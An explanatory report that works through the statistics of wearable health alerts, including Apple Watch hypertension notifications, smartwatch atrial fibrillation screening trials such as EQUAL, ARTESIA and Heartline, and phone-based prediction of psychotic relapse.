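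For adults under 30, the starting probability is 14%, which is odds of 0.163. An alert raises the odds to 0.87, which is a probability of 47%. The same alert therefore means a roughly even chance for a 25-year-old and a four-in-five chance for a 65-year-old.

Jordana Cohen and colleagues published these figures in the medical journal *JAMA* in February 2026. According to HCPLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance*, they took the starting probabilities from a national health survey, using 3,983 participants who represent 127 million adults. University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* adds results by ethnicity:

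| Group | Before | After an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 or over | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |

(Starting from exactly 14%, the formula gives 9.4% after no alert. The published 10% probably reflects an unrounded starting figure slightly above 14%.)

Across all eligible adults, the positive predictive value was 69.1% and the negative predictive value was 79%. Both values imply that about 29% of these adults have hypertension without knowing it.

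The calculation assumes that the watch has the same sensitivity and specificity in every group, but both appear to differ by age in Apple's own data. After adjustment for other differences, sensitivity in people under 60 was 0.69 times the sensitivity in older people, while specificity was 1.09 times as high. For example, both ratios would fit a sensitivity of 52% and a specificity of 86% in the older group, against 36% and 94% in the younger one. With those values, an alert would multiply an older person's odds by only 3.7 and raise the probability from 45% to 75%, not 81%. The absence of an alert would lower it to 31%. Cohen and colleagues' main point still holds, but their figure for alerts in older people may be several percentage points too high.

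### The dispute over false reassurance

Adam Bress, the senior author of the *JAMA* letter, told HCPLive that the danger is that people will wrongly conclude they don't have hypertension. Someone who gets no alert for months might skip a cuff measurement. This worry is greatest for older users, who are the most likely to have hypertension and should be the least reassured by a lack of alerts. The feature's approved description states that users who get no notification may still have hypertension, and Apple tells users during set-up that the watch won't alert everyone with the condition. Neither Apple's study nor Cohen and colleagues' calculation measured whether users understand this.

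The reply is that many of these people would otherwise have had no warning. About half of adults with hypertension worldwide don't know they have it, and the watch works in the background for people who bought it for other reasons. Apple therefore argues that the feature shouldn't be judged as a screening test. Bress partly agrees, telling the University of Utah that it is "a good thing" if alerts lead people to get cuff measurements and treatment.

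Which side is right depends on how wearers respond to getting an alert or not getting one. Suppose 1,000 wearers have undiagnosed hypertension, and half of them would have had a cuff measurement this year without the watch. The watch alerts 412 people, including 206 who would not have had a measurement. If half of those 206 now get one, the watch leads to 103 extra diagnoses. Of the 588 people it doesn't alert, 294 would have had a measurement. The feature reduces the total number of diagnoses only if more than 103 of those 294, or 35%, skip the measurement because they got no alert.

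But suppose 80% would have had a measurement anyway. Then only 82 of the alerted people would otherwise have gone unmeasured. If half of them are diagnosed, the feature adds 41 diagnoses, and it breaks even if 9% of the 470 others skip a measurement. False reassurance is therefore a much bigger risk among people who already see a doctor regularly than among people who never do. A trial could measure both rates by giving the notification to a random half of users and counting cuff measurements and diagnoses in each half.

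A third position is that accuracy hardly matters. In *How Good is the Apple Watch at Detecting Hypertension?*, Folmsbee, a primary care provider in Chicago, imagines 10 million users, 20% of whom have undiagnosed hypertension. The watch would correctly alert 820,000 of those with hypertension and wrongly alert 640,000 others, for a positive predictive value of 56%. Folmsbee argues that all 1.46 million would compete with sicker patients for appointments, and that a somewhat better algorithm wouldn't change this.

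There may be fewer appointments than that, because users who get the alert are asked to measure their blood pressure at home for seven days before they consult a doctor. Those readings could rule out many false alarms, at least for people who own a cuff or will buy one. Still, the objection concerns a burden that sensitivity and specificity don't measure.

### A watch compared with a cuff in the doctor's office

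Ordinary screening also misses people, which weakens the case against relying on a watch that has given no alert. In November 2026, Ming-Zher Poh and colleagues at Google published a study in *Nature* that compared a watch with an office cuff, using 24-hour ambulatory monitoring as the reference standard. Google Research's *Detecting signs of hypertension using wearable sensors* introduces the system, which uses a consumer smartwatch's pulse sensor and accelerometer.

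Like Apple's, Google's software looks for lasting hypertension and doesn't estimate blood pressure at a given moment. IT之家's *谷歌AI新研究* (2026), a Chinese technology report, says the software averages features from 15-second recordings over several days, adds the wearer's height and calculates a probability with logistic regression. The team tested it at five US centres on 196 people who had no history of cardiovascular disease and took no blood pressure drugs.

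Sensitivity was 65.8% for the watch and 55.3% for an initial office measurement, and specificity was 90.0% for both. Yesil (2026), in *Smartwatch AI Outperforms In-Clinic Hypertension Screening*, also gives positive predictive values of 80.6% and 77.8%. All six percentages fit a group of 76 people with hypertension and 120 without:

| | Watch | Office cuff |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found, out of 76 | 50 | 42 |
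| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 65.8% (55% to 75%) | 55.3% (44% to 66%) |
| False alarms, out of 120 | 12 | 12 |
| Positive predictive value | 80.6% | 77.8% |

The advantage of 10.5 percentage points is therefore eight people. Yesil writes that the watch caught "significantly more" cases, but *智能手表也能检测高血压了* (赵, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper, notes that the difference was not statistically significant. The study tested both methods on the same people, so the uncertainty depends on how often one method caught a case that the other missed. If the two methods' misses were unrelated, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 5 points in favour of the office cuff to 26 points in favour of the watch. A study would need roughly 340 people with hypertension to have an 80% chance of confirming a true difference of this size.

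The study also tried the watch as a second test for people whose first office reading was high. IT之家 reports a sensitivity of 78.4%, a specificity of 90.9% and a positive predictive value of 96.7%. The smallest groups that would give these percentages are 37 people with hypertension, 29 of whom the watch flagged, and 11 people without it, 10 of whom the watch correctly left unflagged. With those counts, the 95% interval for specificity runs from 62% to 98%, which is too wide to show much about how well the watch would rule out hypertension after a falsely high office reading. According to 虎嗅's *加个AI功能，旧款智能手表就能测血压？* (2026), repeated cuff readings at home caught more cases than the watch but also produced more false positives.

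Google's higher sensitivity (65.8% versus Apple's 41.2%) doesn't show that its algorithm is better. Apple's threshold gave a higher specificity, its study used home blood pressure readings as the reference standard, and more than half of its hypertensive participants had only stage 1 hypertension. A fair comparison would test both watches on the same people, with both thresholds set to the same specificity.

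A single normal office reading can also falsely reassure people, which is one reason current guidelines call for measurements outside the office as well. An initial office measurement missed 34 of the 76 cases, so a normal reading had a likelihood ratio of about 0.5. It would lower a 45% chance of hypertension to 29%, not far below the 34% that remains after a month without an Apple alert. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different reference standards.

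### What happens when the test repeats

A measurement in a doctor's office happens once, but a phone or watch can test its user every week for years, and each test is another chance for a false alarm. If the condition is rare in any one week, false alarms can outnumber true ones even when the model is good.

Suppose a model warns of psychotic relapse. In any week, 0.4% of patients relapse, and the model has a weekly sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. Among 1,000 patients, four relapse in a given week and the model flags 2.8 of them on average. It also flags 5% of the other 996, or 49.8 people. The positive predictive value is

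$$\frac{2.8}{2.8 + 49.8} = 5.3\%$$

A flag from this model multiplies the odds of relapse by 14, far more than an Apple alert raises the odds of hypertension. The chance of relapse after a flag is still only 5%, because it was so small beforehand.

Over a year, each patient has on average

$$52 \times 0.996 \times 0.05 \approx 2.6$$

false alarms. A clinic with 100 such patients would receive about 259 false alarms and 15 true ones a year, and it would get no warning of another six relapses. For half of the alarms to be true at the same sensitivity, weekly specificity would have to reach 99.7%, or one false alarm per patient every seven years.

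A specificity also needs a unit of time. If the same model ran daily with a specificity of 95% per day, it would produce about 18 false alarms per patient a year. Specificities reported per day, per week and per person can't be compared until they are converted to false alarms per person-year.

This average doesn't show how many people get the false alarms. If each week's errors were independent, 93% of patients who stayed well all year would have at least one. But a model's errors about one person tend to repeat, and Apple's notification provides real evidence of this. In a longer study that the FDA summary describes, Apple checked 187 people without hypertension over six separate 30-day periods. With independent errors and a monthly specificity of 92.3%, only 62% of them would have got through all six periods without an alert:

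$$0.923^6 = 0.62$$

The actual figure was 86.4%, with a 95% interval from 80.2% to 92.5%. Most of the people who got a false alarm got their first one in the first month. Most users can therefore expect few false alarms later. For the rest, a second alert adds little to the first, because whatever caused a false alarm in one month probably caused another in the next.

The same reasoning applies to people who have hypertension. A monthly sensitivity of 41.2% would grow to 96% over six months if errors were independent, but to much less if the watch keeps missing the same people. The summary doesn't include a six-month sensitivity.

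Developers sometimes require two flags in a row to reduce false alarms. Suppose the signs of relapse last two weeks and the model has an independent 70% chance of detecting them each week. Sensitivity falls to 49%, and the alert comes a week later. If false flags are also independent, their rate falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the positive predictive value rises to 44%. But if half of all false flags recur the following week, the rate falls only to 2.5%, and the positive predictive value rises to only 7%. Developers therefore need to measure how errors cluster to know whether the rule is worth the delay.

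### Correcting the probabilities

Some products show a probability, or send an alert when the probability passes a stated level such as 30%. These products need good calibration, which a model can lose when it is used in a group where the condition is more or less common. In Apple's programme, 33% of the people in the training data had hypertension, compared with 64% in the final development test and 31% in the main study.

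Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities to fit a new group without retraining the model. The usual method works on the logarithm of the odds, or logit:

$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = a + b \times \text{logit}(p_{\text{old}})$$

Researchers estimate $a$ and $b$ from people in the new group whose true condition they know. If the probabilities are all too high or all too low, changing $a$ alone may be enough, because it multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor.

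Suppose a model gives correct probabilities in a group where 64% have hypertension, and a company then uses it in a group where 31% do. The odds of hypertension are 1.78 in the first group and 0.45 in the second, so the company can correct for the lower rate by multiplying each user's odds by 0.45/1.78, or about 0.25. A user with a predicted probability of 70% has odds of 2.33, which the correction lowers to 0.59, or a probability of 37%. This works only if the model's input data has the same distribution in both groups among people with hypertension, and also among people without it.

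The slope $b$ corrects probabilities that are too extreme, a typical problem with overfitted models. With $a$ at 0 and $b$ at 0.5, a prediction of 90% becomes 75% and one of 10% becomes 25%. Estimating the slope reliably takes more data than estimating $a$ alone.

As long as $b$ is positive, recalibration does not change the AUC or the combinations of sensitivity and specificity that developers can choose from. It does change who gets an alert at a fixed probability threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the user in the example would get an alert before recalibration but not after it. Developers who recalibrate a model should therefore report its sensitivity and specificity again at the threshold they intend to use.

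### Weighing false alarms against missed cases

Net benefit puts true and false alarms on one scale. It starts from a threshold probability, $p_t$, which is the chance of disease at which a person would be equally content to have a follow-up test or to go without. Someone with a threshold of 20% accepts four unnecessary tests for each case found. With $N$ people, the formula is

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N} \times \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t}$$

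Decision curve analysis calculates net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities ($p_t$) and compares the model with testing everyone and testing nobody. A model is worth using only at thresholds where it beats both. If the model produces probabilities, the investigators also use $p_t$ as its alert threshold, so poor calibration lowers the net benefit.

Apple's notification has one fixed threshold, so its 241 true and 99 false alarms stay the same throughout. Here the follow-up test is a proper cuff measurement, and $N$ is 1,863:

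| Threshold probability | Unnecessary tests accepted per case found | Test those alerted | Test everyone | Test nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.123 | 0.238 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.116 | 0.143 | 0 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 0.107 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.076 | −0.372 | 0 |

A net benefit of 0.107 is equivalent to finding 107 cases per 1,000 people with no false alarms. At a threshold of 30%, using the watch is clearly better than measuring everyone's blood pressure or no one's. At 10% or 20%, measuring everyone would be better.

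Using the watch's alerts to decide whom to test is better than testing everyone or no one only if the probability of hypertension that justifies a test is between 23% and 71%. In this study, the probability of hypertension was 23% after no alert and 71% after an alert. If the threshold is below 23%, even people who get no alert are likely enough to have hypertension to justify a test, and if it is above 71%, an alert isn't enough to justify one.

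Cohen and colleagues estimate that adults under 30 have a 10% chance of hypertension if the watch gives no alert and a 47% chance if it does. For adults of 60 or over, the chances are 34% and 81%. A 65-year-old who skips a cuff measurement because the watch gave no alert is treating a one-in-three chance of hypertension as too low to justify a few minutes with a cuff. Current guidelines recommend a measurement every year from the age of 40, which implies a much lower threshold.

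For a 65-year-old who would otherwise never have had a measurement, the relevant comparison is with testing nobody, and the watch does better at any threshold below 81%. Much of the dispute over false reassurance is about which of these two people is the typical user.

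## Trials of smartwatch screening for atrial fibrillation

A correct alert helps the wearer only if someone acts on it and the action does more good than harm. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly for atrial fibrillation (AF). During AF, the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of contracting properly, so blood can pool there and form a clot, which may travel to the brain and cause a stroke. Anticoagulants, drugs that make blood less likely to clot, prevent some of these strokes but also cause bleeding.

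A watch can therefore prevent a stroke only if several steps succeed. It must alert the wearer to an irregular pulse, an ECG must confirm AF, and a doctor must diagnose it and prescribe an anticoagulant. The patient must then keep taking the drug, and the drug must prevent a clot that would otherwise have formed. Some people drop out at each step, and some patients who would never have had a stroke will bleed because of the drug.

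### How a watch recognises an irregular pulse

A watch's optical sensor records a small wave each time the heart pushes blood through the wrist. The software measures the intervals between waves for about a minute. In a normal rhythm at rest, neighbouring intervals are similar, for example 820, 810, 830 and 815 milliseconds. In AF they vary without a pattern, for example 620, 940, 710 and 1,050. A simple measure of irregularity takes the differences between neighbouring intervals, squares them, averages the squares and takes the square root:

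$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(t_{i+1}-t_i)^2}$$

Here $t_i$ is the $i$th of $n$ intervals. The result is about 16 milliseconds for the first set and 300 for the second. Commercial products use their own measures, but they are all designed to detect this kind of irregularity.

An irregular pulse doesn't prove AF, because extra heartbeats and wrist movements can also disturb the measured intervals between beats, so the Apple Watch repeats the reading before notifying the user. *Accuracy of the Apple watch for detection of AF* says the feature looks for prolonged episodes, and that the US regulator cleared it only for people with no history of AF. An ECG can show whether the rhythm is AF because it also records the small wave before each normal beat, which disappears in AF.

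### The Apple Heart Study

Stanford University and Apple published the first very large study of these notifications in 2019. MacRumors' *Stanford Medicine Publishes Results of Apple Heart Study* (2019) reports that 419,297 people in the United States took part and that the watch notified 2,161 of them (0.52%) over 117 days of monitoring. Among participants aged 65 or over, the rate was 3.2%, according to the *2021 ISHNE/HRS/EHRA/APHRS Expert Collaborative Statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management* (2021).

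People who got a notification could have a video consultation with a study doctor, who checked for emergencies. The study then mailed them an ECG patch to wear for up to seven days. Journal for Clinical Studies' *Apple heart study* gives the numbers for the two middle steps:

| Step | People | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 419,297 | |
| Received a notification | 2,161 | 0.5% |
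| Had a video consultation | Nearly 950 | 44% |
| Received a patch | 658 | 69% |
| Returned a patch with usable data | 450 | 68% |
| Had AF on the patch | 153 | 34% |

Only about one in five notified people returned a usable ECG patch, and these patches confirmed AF in 7% of everyone notified. The true share with AF must be higher, since some people who never returned a patch also had AF. The 34% confirmed among those with usable patches doesn't measure how often the notifications were right either, because the patch arrived some time after the alert and an episode could have ended by then.

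*Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* concludes that 84% of notifications correctly indicated AF. That figure comes from notifications that arrived while someone was wearing an ECG patch, so investigators could check each one against a simultaneous ECG. People who got another notification during the week they wore the patch probably had AF more often than those who didn't, so the share of correct alerts among all 2,161 first notifications may be lower than 84%.

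The study couldn't show whether the notifications helped anyone, because every participant could receive them. Some of the 153 people with confirmed AF might have been diagnosed anyway. The people who were notified were older and more likely to have AF than the other participants, so they would have had more strokes with or without an alert, and comparing the two groups would not have shown the effect of the notifications. The participants were also too young for a study of strokes. Their median age was in the 40s, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults*.

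In August 2026, a Stanford researcher presented data on the next step, treatment, in the European Society of Cardiology congress talk *Prescription of oral anticoagulation after an irregular pulse notification* (2026). The figures do not appear to be public. They could show how often doctors prescribe anticoagulants after an alert, but without a comparison group they could not show whether treatment prevented strokes.

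### EQUAL

In the EQUAL trial, investigators at two Dutch centres randomly assigned 437 people aged 65 or over with no history of atrial fibrillation (AF) to six months with an Apple Watch or to usual care. All had a raised score (at least 2 for men and 3 for women) on CHA₂DS₂-VASc, which estimates stroke risk in people with AF from their age, sex and conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. Their median age was 75.

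TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* reports that patients recorded a 30-second ECG whenever the watch detected an irregular pulse or they felt symptoms. The recording went automatically to two trained cardiac nurses, who reviewed it within 24 hours and discussed suspected AF with a cardiologist. If the cardiologist agreed, the team phoned the patient, whose own cardiologist decided on treatment. The results therefore apply to a watch supported by a clinical team, which few watch owners have.

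| | Watch | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| People | 219 | 218 |
| New AF diagnoses | 21 (9.6%) | 5 (2.3%) |
| Diagnoses in people without symptoms | 12 | 0 |
| Diagnoses of AF that came and went | 19 | 4 |
| People with an emergency department visit | 5.9% | 8.3% |
| Strokes | 1 | 0 |
| Cardiovascular deaths | 1 | 0 |
| Heart attacks | 0 | 2 |

*Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* reports a hazard ratio of 4.40, meaning that new diagnoses occurred at 4.4 times the rate in the watch group as in the usual-care group. The 95% interval is wide (1.66 to 11.66) because there were only five diagnoses under usual care. The share of people diagnosed was 7.3 percentage points higher in the watch group (interval 2.9 to 11.7), or about one extra diagnosis for every 14 people given a watch.

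Twelve of the 16 extra diagnoses were in people without symptoms. The control group presumably contained a similar number of people with silent AF that nobody found. The important question for screening is whether those people go on to have more strokes than the patients who got a diagnosis, and six months was too short to find out. (The American College of Cardiology's *EQUAL* reports that AF came and went in 19% of watch-group diagnoses, but 19 of 21 is 90%.)

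The watch also produced many wrong labels. Of 37 patients with at least one watch ECG first labelled as AF, 17 did not have it, so the positive predictive value was 54%. The 17 isn't a count of false pulse notifications, because wearers recorded these ECGs after either a notification or a symptom, and some false notifications would have led to a normal ECG and so not been counted. The nurses also had many normal recordings to review. The median patient sent 21, which suggests about 4,600 for the whole watch group, or nearly 290 for each extra diagnosis.

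Every patient diagnosed in this trial started an anticoagulant, but the trial was too small and short to show whether the drugs helped. If 1% of such people have a stroke each year, investigators would expect about one stroke in each group over six months. One stroke in the screened group and none in the other is therefore no evidence of harm, and the reverse result would have been no evidence of benefit.

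### Whether brief, silent AF needs treatment

Smartwatch screening could well lead to overdiagnosis, which means finding a condition that would never have harmed the patient. Patients whose AF is found in a clinic often have symptoms, or have AF so much of the time that it appears on an ECG lasting a few seconds. A watch that checks for months will also find people whose AF lasts a few minutes and returns weeks later. If less time in AF means fewer clots, these people have less to gain from an anticoagulant, but they are just as likely to bleed from it.

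Trials of other screening devices give some support to this argument. The American College of Cardiology's review covers the first three in the table, and the fourth comes from the American College of Cardiology's *AMALFI* (2025):

| Trial | People | Screening method | AF found, screened / control | Stroke outcome, screened / control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STROKESTOP | Aged 75–76 | Handheld ECG, used intermittently | More with screening | Modest fall in a combined outcome that included stroke and death |
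| LOOP | Aged 70–90 with risk factors | Implanted monitor | 31.8% / 12.2% | 4.5% / 5.6% |
| GUARD-AF | Aged 70 or over | ECG patch for 14 days | 5.0% / 3.3% | 0.7% / 0.6% |
| AMALFI | Older, at moderate to high stroke risk | ECG patch | Modestly more with screening | 2.7% / 2.5% |

All four trials found more AF with screening, but only STROKESTOP found a clear benefit, which was small. Preventing one event in the combined outcome required inviting 91 people to screening. In AMALFI, more than half of the AF the patches detected was low burden, meaning that patients were in AF only a small part of the time. Wijesurendra, an AMALFI investigator, thought that such screening might therefore have only a limited effect on strokes.

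LOOP's result is closer to inconclusive than negative, though it is often read as negative. Strokes and other clots were 20% less frequent in the screened group. The reported P value of 0.11 implies a 95% interval for the hazard ratio from about 0.61 to 1.05, which includes a large benefit and a slight harm. GUARD-AF stopped early because of the pandemic and recorded few strokes, so its result doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit either.

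ARTESIA tested the treatment directly. Its patients had pacemakers or defibrillators that had recorded AF lasting between six minutes and 24 hours. Investigators randomly assigned them to the anticoagulant apixaban or to aspirin and followed them for a median of 3.5 years. These are the yearly rates:

| | Aspirin | Apixaban | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke or a clot elsewhere | 1.24% | 0.78% | 0.46 points fewer |
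| Major bleeding | 0.94% | 1.71% | 0.77 points more |

So the drug reduces strokes in people with brief AF by about 37%. The aspirin column is better evidence for the sceptics. According to EBSCO's *Apple to Oranges*, doctors typically recommend an anticoagulant when a patient's estimated stroke risk reaches 2% a year, or 2 points on the risk score for men and 3 for women. *Subclinical atrial fibrillation* (Pradhan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives an average score of 3.9 for ARTESIA's patients, yet only 1.24% of those on aspirin had a stroke or other clot each year. Aspirin may have prevented a few strokes, but the score still seems to overstate the risk when AF is brief.

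A second trial, NOAH-AFNET 6, compared an anticoagulant with placebo in similar patients and found no significant benefit. It stopped early, with about half of ARTESIA's follow-up, and its outcome included cardiovascular deaths as well as strokes and other clots. Anticoagulants can't prevent most of those deaths, so including them would have made a real effect on strokes harder to detect.

### The case for screening people at high risk

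EBSCO's reviewers accept that overdiagnosis is a fair worry in general, as with prostate cancers that never grow, but argue that AF is different because its stroke risk recurs every year. Someone diagnosed at 70 instead of 75 gets five more years of protection, so earlier detection probably prevents strokes in people whose risk is already high. But this argument depends on how large the yearly risk is, and ARTESIA suggests that it's lower for brief AF than the usual score predicts.

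A 2026 trial, SINGLE-AF, strengthens the case for treatment. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) describes it as the first randomised trial of modern anticoagulants in people with AF at intermediate stroke risk. HCPLive (2026) reports that 0.5% of treated patients and 1.5% of untreated patients had a stroke, another clot, major bleeding or a cardiovascular death within two years, and that major bleeding did not differ between the groups. The hazard ratio was 0.31, but the confidence interval was wide (0.10 to 0.94) because there were so few events. HCPLive's headline is that the drugs reduced strokes, but these figures are for the combined outcome. The result makes it more plausible that treatment helps people with moderate risk scores whose AF is found by a watch, provided that their AF is as dangerous as that of the trial patients.

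Screening high-risk people also finds many cases quickly. In *Evidence Gaps and Lessons in the Early Detection of Atrial Fibrillation*, Martín-Luján (2025) reports on 149 high-risk patients aged 65 to 85 who checked their heart rhythm with a phone app for 14 days. The app flagged 18 people, and doctors diagnosed 13 new cases of AF during follow-up, so at most 72% of the flags were correct. The study had no comparison group and found no agreed threshold for how much AF justifies treatment.

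The American College of Cardiology's review suggests concentrating on people aged 65 to 74, who bleed less on anticoagulants than older people and may see doctors less often. Half of EQUAL's participants were older than this, as was everyone in STROKESTOP, the trial with the clearest benefit. The proposal is reasonable but needs its own trial.

### From extra diagnoses to strokes prevented

The results of EQUAL and ARTESIA together give a rough idea of what screening might achieve. Suppose 1,000 people like those in EQUAL get a watch. Doctors make 73 extra diagnoses, and all 73 patients take an anticoagulant. If it affects them as apixaban affected ARTESIA's patients, then each year the programme prevents

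$$73 \times 0.0046 \approx 0.34$$

strokes or other clots and causes

$$73 \times 0.0077 \approx 0.56$$

extra major bleeds. Over ten years, that would be about three strokes prevented and six bleeds caused per 1,000 people screened. A stroke often leaves permanent disability and many people recover from a major bleed, so the programme could still be worthwhile, but the margin is thin.

The answer changes if the untreated stroke risk is higher. With the same 37% reduction, strokes prevented would equal bleeds caused at an untreated risk of about 2.1% a year. At 4% a year, the programme would prevent 1.1 strokes a year and still cause 0.56 bleeds. Much of the disagreement about screening is therefore about the yearly stroke risk of people whose AF only a watch has found, which no trial has measured well. EQUAL counted any confirmed episode of 30 seconds or more as AF, while ARTESIA required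 at least six minutes, so EQUAL's group could include people with even less AF than ARTESIA's. But ARTESIA excluded anyone with an episode longer than 24 hours, and long episodes are the easiest for a watch to find.

### Heartline

The Heartline trial comes closest to testing all the steps at once. Apple and the drug company Johnson & Johnson helped run it. Investigators enrolled 34,244 Americans aged 65 or over and randomly assigned them 3:1 to an Apple Watch or no watch. Both groups used a study app.

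TCTMD reported in January 2026 that the investigators would present the results at the American College of Cardiology's meeting in late March. As of early December 2026, no outcome results appear to be public, so it isn't known whether the watch reduced strokes.

The published papers cover recruitment and participation. *The Heartline Experience* (2025) reports that 93% of participants used the app at least weekly after one year and 86% after two. The investigators designed the app to keep participants responding and to get them to see a doctor after a notification, using reminders, health education and reward points. This could prevent the losses that the Apple Heart Study had between notification and seeing a doctor. But people who use a smartwatch outside the trial don't earn these points, so they may follow up less often.

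Hills, Korjian and colleagues (2026) report in *Direct-to-Participant Enrollment in a Virtual Trial* that 11% of the app's 321,272 installations led to enrolment. Participants needed an iPhone and Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. Of those who gave their details, 54% were women, 93% were White and 2.7% were Black.

Even a trial as large as Heartline may not give a clear answer. With about 25,700 people in the watch group and 8,600 in the control group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in strokes of about 0.5 percentage points over two years, from an assumed 2% in the control group to 1.5%. The calculation from EQUAL and ARTESIA predicts a fall of only about 0.07 points over the same period. If that estimate is right, Heartline will probably find no significant difference in strokes, but this will not prove that screening is useless. Two other trials, REGAL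 and SAFER, are also studying what happens to people whose AF was found by screening.

### Anxiety and extra medical visits

Notifications also affect people who turn out not to have AF. In the Apple Heart Study, 1,376 of the notified people answered a survey after 90 days, and 57% of them had contacted a healthcare provider outside the study. This may have led to useful treatment for those with AF, while the others spent time and money on a false alarm. Too few people returned a patch to separate the two groups completely.

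*Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals and home blood pressure*, a Michigan study, followed 86 people without known AF who had contacted the research team about an irregular heartbeat notification. Five turned out to have AF. Of the 76 the team could reach, 34% reported mild anxiety about the notification and 8% reported moderate anxiety. Two had contacted their primary care clinicians, a far smaller share than in the Apple Heart Study, perhaps because participants had already spoken to the research team.

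These percentages are weak evidence about watches. At least 71 of the 86 people got the notification from a blood pressure cuff. Only four reported one from an Apple Watch, and three of those four had also had one from the cuff. The study also left out people who ignored the notification, and they were probably less worried than those who got in touch.

EQUAL provides a randomised comparison, though only for emergency visits. These were slightly less common in the watch group (odds ratio 0.70, interval 0.34 to 1.47). The trial gives no evidence that watches increase emergency visits, but it can't exclude a moderate increase. Its nurses may also have dealt with worries that would otherwise have led to a visit.

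A smartwatch may reduce hospital use among people already diagnosed with AF. The American College of Cardiology's *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow Up Post AFib Ablation* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 168 people having their first ablation, and Consultant360's *Smartwatch-Based ECG Monitoring After AF Ablation Reduces Time to Recurrence Detection* reports fewer unplanned hospital admissions in the watch group. These patients could record an ECG when they felt symptoms and send it to a team that knew them. Someone with no diagnosis who gets a notification at home has nobody to read the ECG, and may respond in ways that hospital records would not capture. EBSCO's reviewers mention avoiding exercise and compulsively checking the pulse, and advise doctors to ask about both.

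## Warnings of psychiatric relapse and who answers them

Doctors have no test for an approaching psychotic relapse comparable to the ECG they can use to check an irregular pulse notification, so someone has to contact the patient and judge how they are doing. More than 80% of patients relapse within five years, even among those whose condition had stabilised, according to Ricci, Sarni and colleagues (2026) in *Biomarkers for Predicting Clinical Deterioration in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders*. A clinic that sees a patient every month or two may learn of a relapse only after it has happened.

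### Learning a person's ordinary days

Warning signs differ between patients. One person may stop sleeping, while another stops going out. Most relapse models therefore learn what each patient's stable days look like, measure how far each new day departs from them, and raise an alert when departures accumulate.

The distance has to take account of how a person's habits go together. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

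$$s = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ holds the day's features, $\mu$ holds their usual values, and $\Sigma$ describes how much each feature varies and how the features move together. Suppose a man tends to sleep longer on days when he stays at home, with a correlation of 0.5. If his time at home and his sleep are both two standard deviations above average, the distance is 2.3. If his sleep is instead two standard deviations below average, the distance is 4.0. The second distance is larger because that combination is much rarer for him, even though each feature is just as far from its average.

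Adler, Ben-Zeev and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Early Warning Signs of Psychotic Relapse From Passive Sensing Data*, used this distance to measure how unusual a neural network's errors were. Their data came from 60 patients in the CrossCheck schizophrenia study. The network learned to rebuild hourly data from stable periods, including movement, calls, nearby conversations, location and sleep. The team averaged the distances over each day and called the day an anomaly if the average passed a threshold set for that patient.

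### What 108% more anomalies means

Eighteen of the 60 people relapsed, some more than once, for a total of 25 relapses. The team treated the 30 days before each relapse as the warning period. These periods contain 726 of the 20,137 days of data, or 3.6%. (The paper prints 0.037%.)

For the median patient, the best model flagged 25% of the days in the warning period and 12% of the stable days. Adler and colleagues report this as a 108% increase in anomalies before relapse. But at the 12% rate, a stable patient would have about 44 anomalous days a year.

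A single anomaly multiplies the odds of a relapse within a month by about 2.1. If 3.6% of all days fall in the month before a relapse, an anomaly raises the probability to about 7%, so roughly 13 of every 14 flagged days would be false alarms.

Counting anomalies over a month works better. If a clinic got an alert when a patient had at least seven anomalous days out of 30, and days were independent, the alert would come in 65% of the months before a relapse and 6% of stable months, and 29% of alerts would be correct. But unusual days tend to come in runs, because a holiday or a cold lasts several days. If anomalies always came in blocks of three days, the alert would come in only 47% of the months before a relapse and in 11% of stable months, and 14% of alerts would be correct. A patient may also take most of the month to reach seven anomalous days, which leaves little time to act.

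These estimates are probably optimistic. The team chose each patient's threshold using some of the days before that patient's own relapse and tested it on other days. Fourteen of the 18 had only one relapse, so for them the tuning and test days came from the same month. A clinic would have no such data for a patient who hasn't relapsed yet. The 42 people who never relapsed supplied only training data, so the study doesn't show how often the system would flag them.

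Results also varied widely between patients. Specificity was 14% or lower for about a quarter of them, so the model flagged at least 86% of their stable days. Alerts this frequent are useless, even if they also cover every day before a relapse.

### When the phone and the notes disagree

Adler and colleagues looked more closely at the four patients who relapsed several times to see whether each had a recognisable signature. They compared the features that changed most with clinicians' notes and concluded that the notes supported the findings, though in places the notes conflict with them.

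Before each of his three relapses, one man moved less and his phone recorded longer sleep. But according to the notes, he had difficulty sleeping around the second relapse and was barely sleeping around the third. The app estimated sleep partly from stillness and an unused screen, so it may have counted time he spent lying awake as sleep. Another patient's phone recorded more conversations before each relapse, although she had mostly stopped speaking by the second. A phone's microphone can also pick up relatives or a television.

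A change that recurs before several relapses could be a useful warning even if the feature is mislabeled. The danger is that a clinician will read "sleeping longer" on a dashboard and believe it. The clinician should therefore start by asking the patient an open question about how things have been, rather than asking them to confirm what the phone recorded.

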